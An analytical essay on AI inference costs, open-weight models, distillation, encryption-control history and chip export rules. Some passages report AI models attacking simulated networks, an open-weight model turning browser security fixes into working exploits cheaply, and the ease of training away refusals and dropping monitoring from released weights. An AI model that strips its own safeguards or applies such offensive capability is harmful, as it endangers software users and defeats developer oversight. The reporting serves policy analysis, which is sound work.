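Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers charge by the million tokens, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose one attempt at a task takes *I* tokens of input and *O* tokens of output at prices *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ, and checking the result costs *v*. If a fraction *s* of attempts succeed, a success takes 1/*s* attempts on average, so

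cost per successful task = (*I* × *p*ᵢ + *O* × *p*ₒ + *v*) / *s*

If an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps on its own, reads 2 million tokens at $1 per million and writes 200,000 at $5 per million, an attempt costs $3. If one attempt in four works, a success costs $12. But if someone paid $60 an hour has to spend ten minutes checking each attempt, a success costs $52, of which $40 is for checking. Checking costs almost nothing when a program can do it. A program can test whether a software exploit works, so an attacker can afford to use a model that usually fails.

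No amount of money helps if *s* is zero. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines expenditure at fixed score as the least an agent must spend to reach a target score (METR, 2026). This measure is finite only if the agent can reach that score.

The terms in the formula can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To get about 27 percent of them right, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 wrote about 5 million that December. The number of tokens fell about ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much.

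### Superhuman Go

Training a program to play the board game Go can cost far more than using it. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

DeepMind did not say how many machines had played those games. In *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost*, Dan Huang calculated from the number of games that DeepMind had used 6,380 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. At Google's rental price of $6.50 an hour per chip in March 2018, the three days would have cost about $3 million. DeepMind also trained a larger version for 40 days, which must have cost much more.

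Playing took four TPUs, which cost $26 an hour at the same price, so the training run cost as much as 13 years of continuous play. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, confused the hardware used for playing with the hardware used for training when he praised DeepMind for training the system "in 40 days, on four TPUs".

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero's method but never released the program. Within about a week, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a free program that volunteers trained by having their own computers play games. Facebook trained a similar program, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 Nvidia chips in about two weeks and published it in May 2018. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), ELF won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Leela Zero took years to train, but its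 last few versions were stronger than ELF.

David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street then made training far cheaper. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which overtook ELF after 19 days on fewer than 30 chips. KataGo used 1.4 chip-years of computing, compared with about 74 for ELF. Renting one of these chips typically cost about $3 an hour then, so KataGo's run would have cost around $37,000.

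Much of the saving came from learning more from each game. Earlier programs learned to judge positions only from who won, which is very little information from a game of some 200 moves. KataGo also learned to predict the score and which player would own each point on the board at the end. When Wu removed those predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. He estimated that this and five other changes together made training about nine times faster, and thought the true figure was probably higher.

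The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is imperfect because nobody outside DeepMind could play against it. Eric Jang, a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo cut computing 40-fold, but he was not certain it was stronger than DeepMind's programs. KataGo was certainly superhuman, though, since it won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both searched the same number of positions per move.

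Wu ran those games on a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and a good gaming card is now faster. Volunteers have since trained KataGo for more than 15,000 chip-days, about 30 times as many as the original run used. Anyone with a gaming computer can download the result and play a superhuman opponent for the price of the electricity.

### Falling prices for a fixed level

Language models have followed the same course, though most users rent them. To measure the fall in prices, Epoch AI chose a benchmark score, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. It then found the cheapest model at each date that scored at least as well and fitted a trend to the prices. It repeated this for six benchmarks and many scores.

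The price per token for a given level of performance fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher for 12 cents.

These rates are probably too high for a forecaster to use. Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, because price per token is a poor measure of cost when a model uses far more tokens. Developers may also have tuned small models to the benchmarks. Epoch AI later acknowledged both problems and estimated, very roughly, that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year.

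The MIT group that made the meek models argument reached the same range by a better method in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). They multiplied the tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by their price, so models that wrote more cost more. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA and 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, the best estimate was also nearly fivefold, but they had so little data that the cost may not have fallen at all.

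A price can fall because the work gets cheaper or because sellers accept less profit. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Those prices fell a little under fivefold a year on both GPQA and mathematics. Better chips accounted for about 1.4-fold of that, leaving about threefold for better models and software. In mathematics, prices fell faster among all models than among open-weight ones, and some of that faster fall may have come from competition.

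Costs also seem to fall more slowly as a capability level gets older. The cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates that the cheapest model of GPT-4's class became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, or threefold a year. Definitions of "GPT-4 class" differ, but a forecaster should hesitate to assume that the first year's rate of decline will continue for five years.

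Even the slower rates of price decline cut costs sharply within two years. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can first do a complex programming task for $50,000. After two years, the same task costs $500 if the price falls tenfold each year, or $2,000 if it falls fivefold.

### What fits on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI asked how soon people could run frontier-level models at home on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500. The card's memory, about 30 gigabytes, limits the size of the model it can run. The model's record of the current text takes 6.6 gigabytes and other software takes about two, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters if each is compressed to roughly half a byte.

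Epoch AI then compared the best open-weight models below that size with the best models of any kind. The open-weight models reached the same level an average of 6.3 to 12.4 months later, depending on which of four measures was used. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent the following July.

Small models may be less useful than their scores suggest. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61 percent on GPQA, about twice GPT-4's score, with perhaps a four-hundredth as many parameters. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 52 percent, below a Google model released a year earlier that had scored only 36 percent on GPQA. Tencent may have optimised Hunyuan-4B for one kind of question, or a small model may be able to learn to reason without much knowledge.

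The memory calculation also assumed short texts of about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models may write 20,000. At that length the record of the text takes up 15 gigabytes and, by the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits shrinks to about 25 billion parameters. An agent working for hours needs to keep track of much more. So the finding is good evidence about answering questions at home but weaker evidence about long tasks.

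Models that run on a single chip or server still seem to trail the best models by a sizeable gap. In Mozilla's figures from September 2026, the best model that ran on one graphics chip scored 23 points below the best model overall on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the best that ran on one server scored ten points below. In Epoch AI's data from August 2025, the gap for one gaming card was 16 points, but the index has changed since then.

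Some larger models run at home too. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* picks DeepSeek V4 Flash as the best laptop model of May 2026. It has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so it runs about as fast as a small model while storing much more knowledge. All its parameters still have to fit in memory, and at half a byte each they would take about 150 gigabytes, so it needs an expensive laptop and heavier compression than that.

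### The cost of an attack

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives costs for a more worrying kind of task. Models attacked simulated computer networks and solved separate hacking problems. One network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens.

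The table pairs each open-weight model with the closed model it came closest to on the hacking problems. The last column covers only problems that both models in the pair solved every time.

| Model | Type | Run of 100 million tokens | Each solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | $85 | $12.50 |
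| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open-weight | $1.19 | $0.28 |

A run with the closed models cost 85 cents per million tokens, far below their list price for new text. This is probably because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and providers charge about a tenth as much for text they have already processed.

The open-weight models were much cheaper, but the last column overstates their advantage. On problems that a model always solves, *s* is 1 and there are no failed attempts to pay for. On a harder problem, a model that costs a tenth as much per attempt but succeeds a twentieth as often costs twice as much per success. In the 32-step attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older, mid-range Claude model, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 only up to step 11. AISI also calculated the open-weight costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the models elsewhere, so its real costs may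 have differed.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 experiment on a harder task. The researchers gave GLM 5.3, a newer open-weight model, public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group or one determined person could afford that but could not have paid to train the model.

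### Why the best results cost more

The best available result has been getting more expensive, even as a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks, and found that it rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the best score costs ten times as much. The range is wide partly because only five to seven models held the record on each benchmark.

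In one extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. If the cost fell five- to tenfold a year, a $3,000 result would cost $3 after three to four years.

Agents raise the cost further. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that they use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot, and running a hundred agents in parallel costs a hundred times as much as running one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Few university teams could afford to increase their use at that rate for long.

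Gartner concludes that cheaper tokens "will not democratize frontier intelligence". Nobody can score this forecast, because it specifies neither a capability nor a date. Gundlach and colleagues similarly worry that access to the best results may concentrate among people and organisations with large budgets.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this burden will last, because every use of a model that thinks for longer costs more. Epoch AI replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best in the world when they came out, so his data could not show how cheap each level of capability later became. This reply is convincing for a fixed task. Epoch AI also conceded that a model below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent, which would eventually slow the fall in cost. Ord's argument holds better for someone who always needs the best result, such as a company whose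 competitors have it.

However, a small budget can buy results that recently required a larger one. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on competition mathematics, a model costing 10 cents to run on the whole test did about as well as a model costing $1 had done three months earlier.

### Running a model at home, on a rented machine or through a service

Individuals can download the largest open-weight models, but few own a computer that can run them. The table uses Epoch AI's figure of about half a byte per parameter. The rented machine has eight Nvidia chips and 640 gigabytes of memory. Karpathy used the same kind to reproduce GPT-2 and paid about $24 an hour for it in January 2026.

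| Model | Memory for parameters | At home | On a rented machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion parameters | 22 gigabytes | one gaming card, under $2,500 | a small part of one machine |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion | 153 gigabytes | a high-memory laptop, with heavier compression | part of one machine |
| Kimi K2 (2025), a trillion | 540 gigabytes | at least 17 gaming cards, about $42,000 | one machine, about $24 an hour |
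| A closed frontier model | not public | impossible | only through the developer or its partners |

Seventeen gaming cards would also draw nearly ten kilowatts, more than most household circuits can supply. So a student can run a small model privately but would have to rent a machine to run one the size of Kimi K2. A start-up or a criminal group could run either.

A service would be cheaper than either for most people. It keeps its machines busy with many customers' requests at once, while a lone user pays for a whole machine even when it is idle. The price of an hour on the rented machine would have bought about 20 of AISI's runs at DeepSeek's July prices. Someone with little work to do therefore pays extra to keep it private.

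The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, cancel their accounts, raise the price or withdraw the model. It can also decide not to offer a model to the public, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that remains after its weights are released, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo this training easily.

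Prices may rise as well as fall. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that competition had pushed AI companies to price aggressively, and that OpenAI was on course to burn $14 billion during the year. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price rise for an open model. DeepSeek's customers could move to another company that hosts the same model, or run it themselves, whereas users of a closed model have to pay the higher price or switch models.

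Running a copy of an open model takes money and work. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, 27 percent named computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24 percent named maintenance and 23 percent named difficult setup. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who runs a copy on its machines, but the customer can take the weights to another company.

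### Inferring who can use a model from who can train it

Epoch AI estimated the cost of frontier training runs and warned that the largest would cost over a billion dollars by 2027, so only the best-funded organisations could afford them. This forecast is about training and does not imply that only those organisations will be able to use the models.

A high training cost tends to give a developer a strong reason to find as many customers as it can. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $41 million, which comes to 41 cents each across 100 million users. A developer may still keep a model to itself because the model is dangerous or because using it privately is worth more than selling it, but neither reason has much to do with the training cost.

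Forecasters could correctly infer who would be able to use the atomic bomb from who could build it, but the same inference would have failed for Go. Facebook gave away a superhuman Go program seven months after AlphaGo Zero was announced in 2017, although a forecaster who knew that AlphaGo Zero's training cost about $3 million might have expected such programs to stay with companies like Google for years.

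## How capabilities spread through publication, leaks and imitation

Some capabilities cost little to create and use, so only secrecy or law can keep them inside large institutions. Strong encryption is the clearest case, because anyone with an ordinary computer and the right method can make a cipher that no intelligence agency can break, and methods are easy to copy. From the 1970s until about 2000, American officials tried to control who had these methods. AI developers and governments now rely on similar secrecy and legal controls, although copying an AI model takes more than reading a paper.

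### Public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, which governments often sent by courier. Public-key encryption removes that step. Each person publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner of the private key can read it.

James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that people could in principle exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one soon afterwards. GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997.

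Diffie and Hellman, who knew nothing of the British work, published the idea in November 1976. The following April, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA. The receiver chooses two prime numbers *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*. The receiver then chooses *e* and *d* so that *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), publishes *n* and *e*, and keeps *d* secret. The sender turns a message *m* into *c*, the remainder when *m*ᵉ is divided by *n*, and the receiver recovers *m* as the remainder when *c*ᵈ is divided by *n*. If *p* is 3, *q* is 11, *e* is 3 and *d* is 7, the message 4 becomes 31, and 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. An eavesdropper would have to factor *n* to find *d*, which is impractical when the primes have hundreds of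 digits.

GCHQ and its allies therefore had the idea to themselves for 6.8 years, and Cocks's method for 3.4. No British official is known to have forecast how long the secret would last, so a duration ratio cannot be calculated. Outsiders found the same thing independently, without a leak, as may happen with any discovery that takes a few clever people and no equipment.

### American limits on research and exports

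American law treated encryption as a munition. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineering society IEEE that researchers who discussed cryptography at international meetings might be breaking arms export rules. On a university lawyer's advice, Hellman presented his students' work himself at a conference that October. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, warned publicly that open discussion of cryptography could seriously damage American intelligence. Researchers later agreed to a voluntary system for showing the agency their papers before publication, and they went on publishing.

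The government had more success with exports. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. At the speed of EFF's DES machine, trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, got round the limit by releasing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a personal computer use public-key encryption. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon reached other countries. Customs officials investigated whether Zimmermann had exported a munition, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people could legally post abroad and scan.

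In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong secret cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a warrant could combine the halves. Officials expected that large government orders would make the chip the standard way to protect calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the part of the signal that identified the chip to the police had only a 16-bit check. A user could try random values until one passed, usually in under an hour, and then make a call the police could not decrypt. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chips.

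From the beginning of 1997, officials let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to add a way for the police to recover keys. The policy was in effect a forecast that key recovery would be normal by the end of 1998. In September 1998 the government dropped the condition for 56-bit products, and in January 2000 it let companies export most encryption products of any strength after a single review. By then export controls could do little to limit the spread of encryption. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of them using strong ciphers.

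FBI director Louis Freeh told a Senate committee in July 1997 that widespread encryption without key recovery would devastate law enforcement's ability to fight crime and terrorism. American courts began counting encrypted wiretaps soon afterwards, and until 2012 their annual reports recorded no case in which encryption had defeated a wiretap. Investigators have had much more trouble since then, as phone and messaging companies began to encrypt by default. WhatsApp, for example, turned on strong encryption for about a billion people in 2016.

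Determined people could get strong encryption from 1991, so officials were wrong to think that licensing could keep it from them. But the export rules did delay it for everyone else, because for years ordinary foreign users of American web browsers got the weak version. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, which attackers could exploit.

### Published methods and moving staff

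The RSA paper gave readers nearly everything they needed to use the encryption method it described. Readers of a paper about an AI model learn that something is possible and roughly how to do it, but they still need the data, the chips and the skill to make a long training run work.

Knowing that something is possible helps others do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. Several other companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, which came out in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth of the computation that o1 did, though Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 speculative.

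Publication also helps the leaders, who read their rivals' papers. Even a company that understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research computing on experiments, so they evidently can't learn everything by copying.

Staff who change jobs take with them what papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. In the best-known example, several senior people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, which became one of OpenAI's closest rivals. But the founders could not take OpenAI's computers or model weights, and had to raise enormous sums to use what they knew.

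Researchers also move to where the pay is higher. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It doubts that copied methods and staff moving between companies let poorer companies make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. This seems right for companies at the frontier. A start-up that only wants to reach last year's standard gains more from them, because it can skip experiments now known to be useless.

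### Released and leaked weights

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code needed to rebuild or study the model. A university team that downloads only the weights can run the model and train it further on new material, but cannot make the next generation.

Some licences for model weights allow almost any use, while others restrict it. Z.ai requires a security review from companies with more than $10 billion in revenue that want to use GLM-5.3, and the Chinese company Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to Kimi K3. Lambert says that courts have not tested many of these conditions. The conditions may influence a bank, but a criminal group will ignore them.

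This route also depends on a few companies continuing to release open models. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024. By April 2026 Meta seemed to be retreating from them, though it has since released Muse Spark Open. Baidu did the opposite and opened its models after DeepSeek's success. A forecaster has to guess what a few executives will decide, much as the CIA had to guess what an Indian prime minister would decide.

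On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and said it would give the weights to researchers who applied, case by case. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but so many people already had the files that it could no longer control who used them. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

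Meta in effect predicted that it could limit LLaMA to approved researchers, but the model leaked after about a week. The leak gave people everything an official release would have, except a legal right to use the model, which mattered mainly to businesses. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone, including most companies.

Thousands of people had access to LLaMA's weights, which made a leak likely. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has to trust far fewer people. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release, so that they could repair their software first. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group got unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors. That was a failure of control, but Anthropic can cut off access through a vendor, which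 isn't possible once someone has downloaded the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

### Distillation, step by step

Three days after Gerganov's program appeared, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca. They had paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 example instructions and answers with one of its models, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them for less than $100. Alpaca followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did, whereas LLaMA had only learned to continue text.

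In distillation, a developer starts with a student, usually an open-weight model that can already produce fluent text, and chooses a stronger model as the teacher. The developer writes or collects questions on the skills the student lacks and has the teacher answer them, showing the steps if possible. The developer then removes bad answers. A program can check mathematics and computer code, and another model can score essays. Finally, the developer trains the student on the remaining answers, tests it, and collects more examples where it is still weak.

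At each point in a training text, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *q* is the probability it gave to the token the teacher wrote, its loss is −log *q*, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the student's parameters to reduce this loss, over millions of tokens, until the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

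The original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google described in 2015, used more information. If the teacher gives each possible token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, the loss is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, so the student also learns the probabilities the teacher gave to the other tokens. Someone who sees only a closed model's text lacks most of this information and needs more examples.

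*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes several cases. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for a hard answer once and can train on it many times.

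Distillation takes little text by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. At $10 per million tokens, they would cost $40,000, which a university team or a criminal group could pay. However, the student model can't be much smaller than its teacher. The table gives scores for R1 and for four of Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems.

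| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it did little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices. A forecaster who looked only at MATH would conclude that a phone could run a model with R1's abilities.

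Distillation is mainly a way of catching up, though a student model can sometimes beat its teacher at a narrow task. Distillation also stops working if the leaders keep their best models private. Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, points out that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires a model to practise by trial and error as well, so the developer still has to build the practice problems and pay for the computing.

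### How much distillation explains

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of building their models largely by distillation, taking billions of tokens from American models in breach of the developers' terms of use. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation.

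The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because even ten billion tokens at $10 per million would cost $100,000, less than 2 percent of DeepSeek's figure. The agencies are right only in that DeepSeek, like any latecomer, benefited from models that cost other companies far more to develop.

Some of the dates don't fit either. The agencies list 12 models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of those models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions that DeepSeek published under the same names, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period they give. Most of the list therefore can't explain the original V3 and R1, though it also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time for DeepSeek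 to use.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless, called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The ministry defended the practice more than it denied that it had happened, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but had promised nothing concrete.

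An American official familiar with those talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese companies' work told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In April, Epoch AI had tried to estimate how much models gain from distillation, which means training on another model's answers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so the two companies had a large gap to make up. Training Qwen models on R1's answers cut computation severalfold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH, but saved less on broader sets of tests. The research model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, and distillation was only part of the reason. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls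 weak, is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

Both sides could then be partly right. On a logarithmic scale, distillation covers about half of a tenfold gap if it saves a factor of three, leaving a factor of 3.3 for everything else, and 70 percent if it saves a factor of five. Calling it "the main reason" is fair in the second case but exaggerated in the first, and the available evidence isn't enough to determine which is correct. The claim that Chinese companies could not compete at all without distillation has much less support.

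Better evidence may come from how Chinese models perform as distillation gets harder. The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious customers, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they receive. If the Chinese companies rely mainly on distillation, their models should fall well behind as these defences improve. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed the defences. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, that month and says it performs as well as models three or four times the size.

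### Controls on chips and overseas computing

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The policy rests on a forecast that Chinese companies cannot get enough computing power any other way and will fall further behind. As of April 2026, there was little evidence for this forecast. Epoch AI tentatively guessed that the overall gap in computing power between the US and China had changed little, and thought this explained why Chinese models had not fallen far behind. But it expected American companies' enormous new data centres to widen that gap, and thought the gap in capabilities was unlikely to narrow much by 2028 or 2029.

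Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in other countries instead of importing them. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule to stop this, which took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already supply this computing have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

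"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, at one site or across linked sites. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is about 15,800 and the limit equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same rating. It could have stayed under the limit by doing the same run on 760 of them, which would have taken about five months instead of two.

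The rule therefore makes it much harder to train a model like GLM-5.5 but only slightly harder to repeat what DeepSeek did in 2024, and its effect will shrink as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Those who expect it to keep Chinese companies from the frontier have a better case than those who expect it to keep older capabilities from anyone.

The most specific forecast comes from Moonshot. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace its next major model would come out in about January 2027, but under the forecast it would come out in July 2027 or later. Anyone scoring the forecast would first need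 to count Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, three months after K3, as an update and not a major release. The forecast will not apply if some overseas data centres get licences, because Moonshot would then keep part of its access.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, estimates that the damage could leave Chinese models "up to nine months" behind their competitors. This forecast is harder to score because any gap from zero to nine months would fit it.

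The same rule deleted an export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. The American government once treated a free encryption program as a munition, but it now controls exports of chips and not of model weights. That is probably more realistic, because files are much easier to copy than chips.

### What open-weight developers held back

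Just Security argued that restricting Mythos "only buys time", because other companies, including Chinese ones, would soon match it. Chinese developers have since begun to impose short restrictions of their own.

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners could use it during that time. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights before.

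Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, and writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from later training. The table gives the company's own results, as listed by Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
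|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench, exploiting them | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The model scored 84.5 on CyberGym both at its announcement and at its release, so either the extra work left the ability intact or Z.ai did not repeat the test. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring and train away the refusals. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release. By October, Epoch AI had used it to build its Firefox exploits.

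*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". It also suggests, from early tests of other open models, that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies. Brockman gave no date or measure, so nobody can judge whether his warning was accurate, and his company sells a closed alternative. The two weeks were useful mainly to the partners who had access.

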